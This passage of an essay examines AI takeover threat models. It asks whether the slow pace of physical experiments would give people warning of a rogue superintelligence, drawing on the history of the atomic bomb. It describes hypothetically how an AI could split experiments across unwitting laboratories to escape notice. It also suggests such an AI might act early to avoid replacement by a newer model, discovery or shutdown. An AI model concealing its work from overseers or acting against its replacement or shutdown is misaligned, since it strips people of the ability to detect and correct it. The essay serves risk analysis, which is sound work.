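The Desystemize reader who mentioned air travel and social media pointed out that a faster pace can be hard to cope with even if it has limits. The European Union's AI law took a little over three years to go from first proposal to being in force. If AI progress became ten times faster, about 33 years of progress at the old rate would fit into that time.

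Another reader agreed with Lysford that the need for experiments rules out an overnight explosion, but still thought a rogue superintelligence was plausible enough that it was hard to relax. The reader mentioned the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after reading that another physicist had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. The reader noted that people still needed experiments to turn Szilard's idea into reactors and bombs.

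When Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, he didn't know which element would sustain one. Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in late 1938 while doing experiments for a different reason. The first reactor ran in 1942 and the first bomb exploded in 1945, so the world had almost twelve years between the idea and the weapon.

If Amodei's guess of a tenfold speed-up applied, twelve years would shrink to about 14 months. Building the factories might take longer, but a year or two of warning is a reasonable guess for a new technology of this kind. Simpler inventions would give less warning. Governments that already have an emergency plan could do a lot in a year, far more than in a weekend, but a year is probably too short to agree on new laws and build new institutions from nothing.

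A big physical project leaves traces, but they serve as a warning only if somebody notices them, and that may take an expert. The Manhattan Project hid its purpose from most of its own workers, and Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945. Yet in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb.

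An AI's experiments might be easier to miss. They could be small, and the AI could divide the work among ordinary laboratories that each saw only one part. As more laboratories take instructions from AI systems, unusual requests will stand out less. Chan and colleagues add that companies use their newest systems internally first, so outsiders could miss much of the automation of AI research. They might therefore get no warning from laboratory work until a very capable AI already existed.

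A patient AI might not care how long experiments take. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that once people lose control, they will probably never regain it. The AI would then have billions of years to carry out its plans. If it can gain control using existing technology, slow experiments delay only what it does afterwards, when people can no longer stop it.

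Waiting is harder for an AI that doesn't yet have control. Its developers may replace it with a newer model that has different goals, and researchers may find out what it intends. These risks give it a reason to act early, perhaps before it is ready. A long series of experiments would add to the risks by giving people more time to discover the plan or shut the system down.

But people may shorten the wait themselves. Companies already want AI to run laboratories, and the industrial explosion would also put robots in charge of factories. An AI that behaved well throughout could end up directing much of the physical economy without having to hide any experiments.
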